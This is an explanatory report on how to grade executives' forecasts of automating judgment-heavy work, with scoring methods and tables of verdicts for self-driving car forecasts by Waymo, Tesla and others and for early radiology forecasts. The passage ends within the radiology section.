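# How well technology executives have forecast the automation of work that needs judgment

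## What counts as a forecast of automation, and how can it be scored?

A forecast of automation is a statement that machines will take over some piece of human work by some future time. Technology executives make such forecasts in interviews, on calls with investors, in essays and on social media. Many of the best known concern work that needs judgment, where the right action depends on context and nobody can fully reduce it to rules. Driving and reading medical scans need judgment in this sense, while adding up invoices does not. Moderating online posts also needs it, because whether a post is hateful depends on who wrote it, to whom, and whether the writer meant the words or was quoting someone else.

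Students may use these forecasts to choose a profession, and governments may use them to decide which rules can wait. How often the forecasts come true therefore matters, but the answer depends a good deal on how a grader interprets each forecast and which forecasts the grader counts.

### One sentence, three claims

Suppose that at the start of 2022 the head of a software company said, "Software will handle 90% of insurance claims by the end of next year." Settling a claim takes judgment, since an adjuster must decide whether the damage matches the claimant's account and whether the policy covers it. The forecast has at least three possible meanings, even though it sounds definite.

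A capability claim is about what a machine can do to a stated standard. Read this way, the forecast means that software could settle 90% of a fair sample of insurance claims as well as an experienced adjuster. A test could check that even if no insurer had bought the product. A deployment claim is about ordinary use at a stated scale, so the forecast would mean that 90% of the insurance claims customers file are settled without a person deciding them. A displacement claim means that adjusters lose the work or are no longer needed. Full deployment would not guarantee displacement, because insurers might keep their adjusters to check the software or to argue over the hardest 10% of cases.

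AI may be able to do a task before anyone uses it for that task. Planned Obsolescence's blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten of its author's own forecasts about AI. In January the author gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. By August the author thought "every component is there" but knew of no case of an AI doing it. Perhaps an AI agent could plan the party, but only with more setup and expense than most people would accept for a birthday party. The author marked the forecast as unclear, which is fair because the forecast was about ability and most of the available evidence was about use.

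### What a scorable forecast needs

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a quantity, a population and a resolution criterion, which is the observation that would settle whether it came true. The insurance sentence has a date and a quantity, but its population is unclear. It could cover car windscreens in one country or every policy in the world. The 90% is also ambiguous, since nine in ten claims by number might be a small part of the money.

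The word "handle" causes the most trouble because it leaves open what would make the forecast true. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to posing questions for AI forecasting agents, discusses a similar question, whether the driverless-taxi company Waymo will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they would come months apart. Forecasts with money and a deadline attached can have the same problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would sell cultured meat for under $100. The outcome was still in dispute near the end of 2021 and needed an arbiter, because the terms didn't define "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant".

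Forecasting platforms try to settle such matters beforehand. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, name a source for the answer, deal with edge cases and plan for the source disappearing. They also recommend a test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant given the question could say definitively if the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, so a writer could instead ask whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking by economic output before 2050. That question passes, but it captures only part of what the asker wanted to know.

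Executives almost never specify what would make their forecasts true or false, so the grader has to write a criterion afterwards, and a grader who dislikes the forecaster can write a harsh one. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends looking for the most reasonable testable version of a statement, without strengthening claims the grader dislikes or weakening claims the grader favours. It also recommends holding forecasters to their original words, because people misremember their own predictions as better than they were. If those words support two readings, the grader should score both and say so.

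### Hedges, conditions and targets

If the invented forecast said only that software "may" handle 90% of insurance claims, it would not rule anything out. Listeners would still take it as a prediction, but they would disagree about how likely the event was. Tetlock's (2016) lecture slides, *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, give a range of 9% to 64% for "it might happen" and 22% to 89% for "a real possibility". A speaker who uses such a phrase can claim foresight if the event happens and caution if it does not. "I am optimistic that" commits the speaker slightly more, since it implies that the event is more likely than not, but it doesn't indicate how much more likely.

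The proviso "subject to regulators" instead makes the forecast conditional. If regulators forbid automatic settlement, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. If they allow it but the software cannot do the job, the forecast was wrong. A grader therefore has to find out what prevented automatic settlement.

A company target counts as a forecast here only if the executive also expects to meet it. Other targets are unscorable, whether or not the company hits them. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, defines a forecast as the most accurate prediction one can make from the available information, and a goal as what one would like to happen. An executive may sensibly set a target with a 30% chance of success to hurry the engineers, so missing it is only weak evidence about the executive's judgment. Targets can be hard to distinguish from forecasts,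 because a statement such as "we will settle 90% of insurance claims automatically by next December" can be a target, a prediction or an advertisement.

### Five verdicts and a stretch factor

Each forecast gets one of five verdicts. It is on time if it came true by its deadline and late if it came true afterwards. It is wrong if the deadline has passed and it has not come true, but the verdict changes to late if it comes true later. It is still open if the deadline lies ahead and the event has not happened. It cannot be scored if it is too vague to test or if nobody has published the necessary evidence. A forecast that something will not happen by a given date gets its final verdict at the deadline.

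The forecast window is the time between the statement and its deadline. Dividing the time that the event really took by that window gives the stretch factor. In the invented case the window runs from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023, or two years. With some equally invented history, the one sentence earns three verdicts:

| Reading | Resolution criterion | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
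|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software matches experienced adjusters on 90% of a fair sample | It did so in mid-2023 | On time | 0.75 |
| Deployment | 90% of filed insurance claims go through without a human decision | The share reached 90% at the end of 2025 | Late | 2 |
| Displacement | Insurers need only a tenth as many adjusters | Adjusters' jobs fell by 10% | Wrong | More than 2.4, and rising |

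The same miss produces a larger stretch factor when the forecast window is shorter. An event that arrives three years after a six-month forecast has a factor of 6, while one that arrives twelve and a half years after a ten-year forecast has a factor of 1.25. Both forecasts missed by two and a half years. Factors can also fall below 1. Planned Obsolescence found that AI reached its milestones about 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but it adds that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Judgment-heavy work is by definition hard to specify, so its stretch factors will probably be higher.

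A forecaster's score can depend heavily on who does the grading. Armstrong and colleagues took the predictions for 2009 from a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, split them into 172 statements, and asked nine volunteers to grade them. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and 11% were unclassifiable. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The volunteers were not especially strict, since they accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and some of those successes would count as late under the verdicts above.

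### When the forecaster gives a probability

A verdict on whether a forecast came true treats a confident forecaster and a doubtful one alike. Stated probabilities allow finer measures, starting with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a well-calibrated forecaster calls many events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. In an example from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, nine of the 12 forecasts given a probability of 75% come true, which is perfect calibration. Two of the eight forecasts given a probability of zero also come true, which shows overconfidence.

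The Brier score grades each forecast by the squared error (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the insurance forecast failed, an executive who had given it 90% would score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and a colleague who had given it 60% would score 0.36. If it came true, they would score 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts. The original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these figures.

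The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and the maximum is 0. Using natural logarithms, a 90% forecast scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the forecast scores ln 0.1, or about −2.30, because it gave that outcome only a 10% probability. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score when forecasts are nearly certain. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score only from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic penalty, to −4.61. A forecaster who gave a 100% probability to an event that doesn't happen scores minus infinity.

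Both rules are "strictly proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. However, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that average scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of events, since some events are easier to predict than others.

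Few executives can be graded in this way, because few give numbers. In Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, executives mostly say "probably", "likely" or "I would guess", and the numerical probabilities come mainly from researchers and commentators. A grader could convert the words to numbers, but Tetlock's range for "probable" is 55% to 90%, which gives a Brier score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.81 if the event doesn't happen. The score would then depend as much on the conversion as on the forecaster. Scores based on only a few forecasts are also unreliable, since a perfectly calibrated person who makes five independent forecasts at 80% will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

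### Which forecasts reach the count

People are more likely to remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Shortform's *Superforecasting Summary*, a digest of a book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, cites the 2007 forecast by Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". People still laugh at this forecast, but nobody can strictly score it without knowing what "significant" meant. Some collections have this bias by design. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an unsigned web page, lists 44 failed statements by 30 people and deliberately excludes successes, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

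Six of those 44 statements come from one person, and another version of the list by Keenable, with one entry per person, has only 29. Repeated forecasts are not independent evidence. Someone who says "next year" six years running has probably made one mistake about the difficulty of the problem, but counting every statement gives six mistakes. Repetition can also produce a success, since a person who says "next year" for long enough may eventually be right.

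Optimists are also more likely to publish their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it, and that people who collect forecasts tend to overlook predictions that something won't happen by a given date. For example, Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and one dataset recorded Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that these biases shift the median date by less than a decade. People also tend to enter fields whose prospects they rate highly. AI Impacts notes this elsewhere about AI researchers, and it is presumably true of company founders too.

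Scoring forecasts before their deadlines introduces a subtler bias, in the forecasters' favour. A forecast with a 2030 deadline can come true early but cannot fail until the deadline passes, so counting all the forecasts settled today makes those with later deadlines look more successful than they may turn out to be. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew every probability exactly, and found that even this forecaster seemed to underestimate the chances of events when the forecasts were scored too soon. In real data from Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 events had deadlines still ahead, yet including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. The effect can be far larger in a small collection. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that 7 of 41 questions about dates had resolved,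 6 of them early.

Lehmann's remedy is to count only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Success rates should therefore include only forecasts with deadlines up to December 2026. A forecast for 2028 that has already come true is on time, but it stays out of the success rate until 2028.

Clerical mistakes can also distort results. One well-known finding was that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

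The best way to avoid choosing forecasts to suit a conclusion is to select them without regard to how they turned out. To be included in this report, a forecast must be public, dated and about work that needs judgment. Forecasts too vague to score are still included and are marked "cannot be scored". The forecasters are executives, except for some researchers without an executive post, who are included if their forecast shaped the debate and are labelled as researchers.

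## Did cars drive themselves when executives said they would?

People in more than a dozen American cities can now call a driverless taxi. Between 2015 and 2020, executives at Google, Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Tesla predicted this and much more, with most of their deadlines falling between 2017 and 2021. The first public driverless taxis arrived in that period, in the Phoenix area in 2020. Large fleets took much longer than the executives expected, and no company yet sells a private car that can drive anywhere without supervision. Many disputes about these forecasts depend on which of these three the executive promised.

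### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road constantly and correct the car's mistakes. At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay in the driver's seat, ready to take control. For that reason, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) counts only Levels 4 and 5 as unsupervised. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within limits such as one city, certain roads or fair weather. If it can't handle a situation, it must stop safely by itself. A Level 5 car could go wherever a competent human driver could.

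The levels depend on who is responsible for watching the road, so a car can drive very well and still be Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is Level 2 in customers' cars because the driver must supervise it. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* describes a debate over whether FSD is "effectively" Level 4. One reader prefers the slang term "L2++" for a system that can often drive the car in good weather but may need the driver at any moment.

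Safety figures for supervised cars do not show how safely the cars would drive alone. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting, puts the rate of major accidents for cars using Tesla's driver assistance at one ninth of the American average. A person was supervising those cars, so the figure describes the car and driver together.

Even Level 4 cars get some human help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses data from California's regulator on Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. That is still very different from having a person in each car, since one remote worker can look after many cars.

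### What was on the roads by late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It has offered driverless rides in Phoenix around the clock since 2020, according to Recall's *Tekedra Mawakana* (2024), a summary of a talk by Waymo's co-chief executive. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Waymo's paid rides at about 200,000 a week in early 2025 and 450,000 that December. By November 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 cars in 14 cities.

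Freeways have been a weak point for Waymo, which stopped using them for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard calculates that its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September. Fortune reported that in November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and that the company paused freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported two safety recalls by the end of that month, one of which had no fix yet.

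The safety record is nevertheless good. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The company did this analysis itself, but it included crashes that other drivers caused.

Tesla's service started later and is much smaller. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) reports that when the service opened on 22 June 2025, Tesla had 10 or 12 cars in a limited area, monitored them remotely, and put an employee in the passenger seat in case of trouble. Tesla began carrying passengers without an employee in the car in early 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Tesla's safety statistics for the service start on 22 January, so that is a reasonable date for the change.

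At first only a few cars drove without a human monitor. As late as August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. The unsupervised mileage Tesla reported grew rapidly, from 380,000 in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) to 1 million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include supervised driving. The fleet had just over 1,300 cars.

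Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory over Waymo in October, after Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla across the country.

### Forecasts from Google, Waymo and the car industry

The table below paraphrases the forecasts. Where a forecast names only a year, the deadline is the last day of that year.

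| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | The team is committed to making sure Urmson's 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | Displacement | Teenagers still learn to drive | Cannot be scored (a goal) | None |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Ford will have a high-volume Level 4 car, with no steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service in 2021 | Deployment | Ford never launched one | Wrong | More than 1.9 |
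| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Deployment | People still drive most Lyft rides | Wrong | More than 2.0 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | Displacement | Private cars remain common | Wrong | More than 1.0 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Its Cruise unit will launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Deployment | Small paid service in San Francisco from June 2022, since closed | Late for any service, wrong for "at scale" | 2.2, or more than 4.3 |
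| March 2018 | John Krafcik, Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Deployment | About 4,000 cars and over 500,000 trips a week | Wrong | More than 1.8 |
| October 2025 | Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo | One million trips a week by the end of 2026 | Deployment | Over 500,000 | Still open | None yet |
| February 2026 | Waymo | Service in San Diego and Denver, among other cities, during 2026 | Deployment | Both open by 2 September | On time | 0.6 |

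Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, made the remark in a TED talk. "Committed to making sure" expresses a goal, and Urmson gave little sign in the talk of how likely he thought success was. A grader who treats the remark as a forecast should mark it wrong, because a self-driving service in part of Phoenix does not make a driving licence unnecessary.

Fields, then Ford's chief executive, was specific about the product, and the industry did eventually build it. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* mentions the purpose-built pods that Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, has in Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. But the forecast was about Ford, whose self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022. Fields might reasonably blame his successors for giving up, though his forecast depended on Ford continuing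 to fund the work.

General Motors did get driverless taxis onto the road through Cruise. But in October 2023 one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, and California suspended its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Contrary Research still lists Cruise among the three major providers to have launched in the United States. Whether the forecast came true depends on the meaning of "at scale", which the company did not define, but most people would not use the phrase for a few dozen cars working at night in part of one city.

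Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave the figure of "up to 20,000" vehicles when he announced a deal with the carmaker Jaguar. Strictly, any smaller number would fit that wording, even zero. The most reasonable testable reading is that Waymo expected a fleet of roughly 20,000, and on that reading the forecast was wrong. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Waymo planned to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, reaching that number will have taken about twice as long as Krafcik forecast.

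Mawakana's forecast is the most likely to resolve next. In the interview *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*, Mawakana said, "you should expect us to be offering 1 million trips per week" by the end of 2026. The wording makes this a forecast as well as a target. Mawakana repeated the figure in February, when Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week (Claims Journal, 2026). An undated outside forecast by FutureSearch gave a median of 650,000 for the next figure Waymo's parent company would report, with a 25% chance of more than 780,000. Waymo will very likely fall short of 1 million, because it would have to nearly double its rides in the last weeks of the year.

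Waymo's shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. In February it expected to open in five more cities during 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that San Diego and Denver were open by September. Waymo had already opened in other cities by then, and Claims Journal reports that it can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months.

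The early forecasts were much more accurate about when the first driverless taxi would carry the public than about how quickly such services would become common. General Motors named 2019, Ford named 2021, and Waymo did it in 2020. Six years after the Phoenix launch, Waymo provides about a fourteenth of the trips that Krafcik had in mind.

### Musk's dates for Tesla

Musk has forecast self-driving cars more often than any other executive in this report. Hudson Labs (2026) has graded 151 of his public predictions about Tesla since February 2019, on driving and other subjects. The rows below for 2019 and 2020 rely on its list. Hudson Labs grades any prediction that missed its deadline as "No", so the verdicts here distinguish predictions that came true late from those that were wrong.

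| Made | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Capability | FSD in customers' cars still needs supervision | Wrong | More than 5.4 |
| January 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country "within two years" | Capability | They cannot | Wrong | More than 5.4 |
| February 2019 | A driver can sleep until the destination by the end of 2020 | Capability | The driver must stay attentive | Wrong | More than 4.1 |
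| April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Deployment | About 1,300 | Wrong | More than 4.4 |
| April 2020 | Robotaxis in some markets in 2021, if regulators approve | Deployment | Austin, June 2025 with a monitor, January 2026 without | Late | 3.1 or 3.4 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for Level 5 complete in 2020 | Capability | FSD remains at Level 2 | Wrong | More than 13 |
| September 2020 | A fully autonomous $25,000 Tesla in about three years | Deployment | None on sale at that price | Wrong | More than 2.0 |
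| October 2020 | A limited test release of FSD on 20 October | Deployment, at Level 2 | Released that day | On time | 1.0 |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June | Deployment | Paid in June 2025, unsupervised in January 2026 | On time for "paid", late for "unsupervised" | 0.9 or 2.4 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year | Deployment | Eight cities in two states | Wrong | More than 3.1 |
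| By June 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of robotaxis, if not a million, in 2026 | Deployment | About 1,300 | Still open | None yet |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the second quarter of 2027 (Tesla) | Deployment | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |
| December 2026 | "99% confident" that unsupervised driving will work everywhere in 2027 | Capability | Deadline ahead | Still open | None yet |

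Musk made the first of these forecasts in an interview with Fortune magazine. Several of the forecasts were based on the same belief, that the software was a year or two from being finished, so they are not independent tests.

The best-known forecast is Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis. Condon's story for the Associated Press dates it to January 2024, but Hudson Labs places it at a Tesla presentation in April 2019. It was wrong on either date. Musk reasoned that Tesla did not need to build a taxi fleet, because a software update would turn its customers' cars into taxis. A million robotaxis in a year would have been possible if the software had been ready, so the forecast failed almost entirely because Musk was wrong about what the software would be able to do.

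Musk made some of the 2020 forecasts subject to regulatory approval, but that condition does not excuse them. Hudson Labs notes that the software still needed human supervision, so regulators had no finished driverless system to approve. Regulation does not excuse the forecast for half the population either. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, reports that Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida in December 2026. Even if it had covered every resident of both states, it would have reached about a sixth of Americans.

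In 2016 Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself from coast to coast by the end of 2017, and he later confirmed that the car would also charge itself. A reader quoted by CleanTechnica thinks such a trip has now happened, about nine years after the forecast, though people did the charging. If a trip with human charging and a person ready to intervene counts, the forecast took 7 to 8 times as long to come true as Musk predicted.

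Musk also forecast when FSD would be approved abroad, but the product was driver assistance, so approval would not have meant that the cars drove themselves. In January 2026 he expected approval in Europe and China by February. That forecast was wrong for China, and according to 刘 he was still hoping for Chinese approval in December.

### Does a safety monitor spoil the hit?

Musk's most impressive forecast about driving was for Austin. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would launch unsupervised FSD as a paid service there that June, and passengers were paying for rides on 22 June.

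A defender can say that the monitor hardly matters because the software drove the car and nobody sat behind the wheel. A careful company would also keep an employee on board for the first months even if it thought the car was ready, so the monitor's presence does not prove the car needed one.

Musk had forecast "unsupervised" driving, and a person who sits in the car in case of trouble is supervising it. Tesla had for years sold software that drove while a person watched, so the new part of the forecast was that no one would be watching. If a monitor were acceptable, Tesla could have met a similar forecast much earlier by putting an employee in each car and charging a fare.

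A grader who counts Tesla's service as driverless despite its safety monitor should apply the same standard to other companies. Waymo launched a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers, but people usually date its driverless service from 2020. By that standard, Waymo's driverless service would have started almost two years earlier, and General Motors could have met its 2019 deadline by putting enough employees in its cars to monitor them.

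The fairest score for Musk is on time for the paid service and late for the removal of supervision. A single verdict should be "late", because driving without supervision was the hard part. The delay was less than seven months, though, and the stretch factor of 2.4 looks poor mainly because the forecast window was only five months long. This forecast was much better than those of 2015 to 2020.

### Why the last part was so slow

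The mix of driving situations misled people. Most driving is routine, so software can learn to handle most miles quite early. The remaining trouble comes from what engineers call the long tail, situations that are individually rare but extremely varied.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. On a 15-mile demonstration, it has about a 98.5% chance (0.999¹⁵) of making none. An executive could ride in it every day for weeks without seeing one and conclude that the car was nearly finished. Tesla's robotaxi fleet now drives about 230,000 miles a day, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). A fleet driving that far with the same error rate would make about 230 dangerous mistakes a day.

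Suppose that those mistakes come from 1,000 different situations, each of which arises once in a million miles. Fixing one of them completely lowers the rate of mistakes by only a thousandth. Engineers also have to find it first, and seeing it ten times takes about ten million miles of driving. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million. Each further tenfold improvement involves situations ten times rarer, so collecting the same number of examples takes about ten times as much driving.

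Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why examples alone may not be enough. In January 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Waymo released a software update, but Mawakana said it was not a complete fix because each encounter with a bus is different, Claims Journal reported. The car has to judge what the bus, the children and the other drivers are doing.

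Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how Waymo uses a model trained on images and language to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. That model is too slow to control the car, so a faster system drives, using hints from the model.

Simulation can supply some of the missing experience. Replaying a recording of a dangerous lane change is of limited use because the other cars do not react if the software brakes or swerves, so Waymo uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds. These let it practise events that its cars have rarely or never encountered, although they can still omit things their designers did not think of and get human reactions wrong.

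Human supervision can hide a car's limits, because when a driver takes over early, nobody learns what the car would have done next. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it becomes fully autonomous is a "false summit", since only driving without a person exposes the system to the consequences of its decisions. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because its competitor Tesla took roughly that route. Tesla's unsupervised rides in Austin are evidence against the strongest version of the argument. But Tesla has so far offered such rides only in limited areas, and a reader quoted by CleanTechnica says that Tesla workers spent months labelling Austin's important road features beforehand.

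Finally, a company has to show that the rare failures are rare enough. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a certain kind of accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. US road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. To show with the same confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. That is more than the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo (2026) had reported by October.

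Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Tesla reports that its robotaxis caused no injuries between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车. The service had driven one million unsupervised miles by early September. A million miles without an injury could still occur with a true rate of up to three per million, so this record is encouraging but much weaker than Waymo's.

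The long tail also explains why Level 4 came first. A company that chooses its city can avoid snow, unfamiliar road signs and, when necessary, freeways. It can map the streets in detail, send staff to recover a stuck car and add the harder conditions later. A private owner expects the car to work on any road, without a recovery team nearby.

Besides rare situations, funding cuts and missing regulations also caused delays. Ford and General Motors stopped funding the work, and Claims Journal reports that Waymo expands much more slowly where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Neither reason explains why Tesla, which kept investing and could operate in Texas, did not remove the safety monitors from its cars until 2026. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that better AI alone will not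 be enough, because even the best models still hallucinate and a moving car cannot try again after a mistake.

### The deadlines in 2027

On its October 2026 investor call, Tesla moved its date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027. Dow notes that the usual answer had been "end of next year". An easy test of the new forecast is whether an ordinary customer can legally ride in their own Tesla without watching the road. Selling Cybercabs to individuals would be weaker evidence, because those cars work only inside set areas.

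At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). He said he would be "shocked" if it failed, but added that availability would depend on regulators (trend, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*, 2026). His forecast is therefore about the technology's capability rather than its availability. It is also one of the few executive forecasts that include a probability, and if it fails, its Brier score will be almost the worst possible.

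The forecast will be hard to test, because nobody will be able to collect ordinary evidence that unsupervised driving works in countries that forbid it. By the third quarter of 2026, nine EU countries had approved FSD, and only with a supervising driver. A fair test would measure whether the cars can drive without intervention at least as safely as local people in a random sample of countries, including some with bad roads and heavy snow. Musk's record is a reason to doubt the 99%, since every capability forecast in the table whose deadline has passed was wrong. The software has improved enormously since those forecasts, but "everywhere on Earth" includes all the rare situations that are hard to drive in, and Tesla has so far shown only that its cars can drive unsupervised in parts of two warm American states.

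## Did AI replace radiologists and other doctors on schedule?

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, once seemed easier to replace than drivers. Their images were already digital, and developers could train a computer on old scans without endangering anyone. In October 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The United States has more radiologists today than it had then, but not enough to meet demand. Hinton was much more accurate about the technology than about the profession, as AI has become very good at reading many kinds of scan.

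### What Hinton, Khosla and Rometty forecast

In the fuller version of Hinton's remark given in The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

Hinton's remark combines a capability claim, that AI will read images better, with a displacement claim, that the country will need no more radiologists. His advice to stop training them would be sound only if both claims were true. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, thinks the prediction about diagnosis was within Hinton's expertise but the advice depended on many things outside it. At the time, nobody on stage objected, and Gans found the argument compelling.

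Hinton was a researcher with a part-time post at Google, not an executive, but this report includes him because his forecast shaped the debate. The investor Vinod Khosla, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further. In 2012 he concluded that software could replace at least 80% of doctors, according to Imaging Technology News. In a 2014 interview with MIT Technology Review, he put the figure at 80% of what doctors do, a much weaker claim. *Venture capitalist*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, records two later forecasts with dates and notes that Khosla's firm was an early investor in an Israeli AI company.

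In 2017, Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, predicted that by the end of the year the company would have trained Watson, its question-answering system, on cancers that account for about 80% of cases worldwide.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Vinod Khosla | Software could replace at least 80% of doctors | Displacement | Doctors still do most medical work | Cannot be scored (no date) | None |
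| 2014 | Vinod Khosla | Machines can replace about 80% of what doctors do | Capability | AI does well in some tests of diagnosis | Cannot be scored (no date) | None |
| October 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, researcher | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten | Capability | Better on many single findings, still behind on hard cases of all kinds | On time for single findings, wrong for the full range | 0.2, or more than 2.0 |
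| October 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, researcher | The country already has enough radiologists | Displacement | A shortage | Wrong | More than 2.0 |
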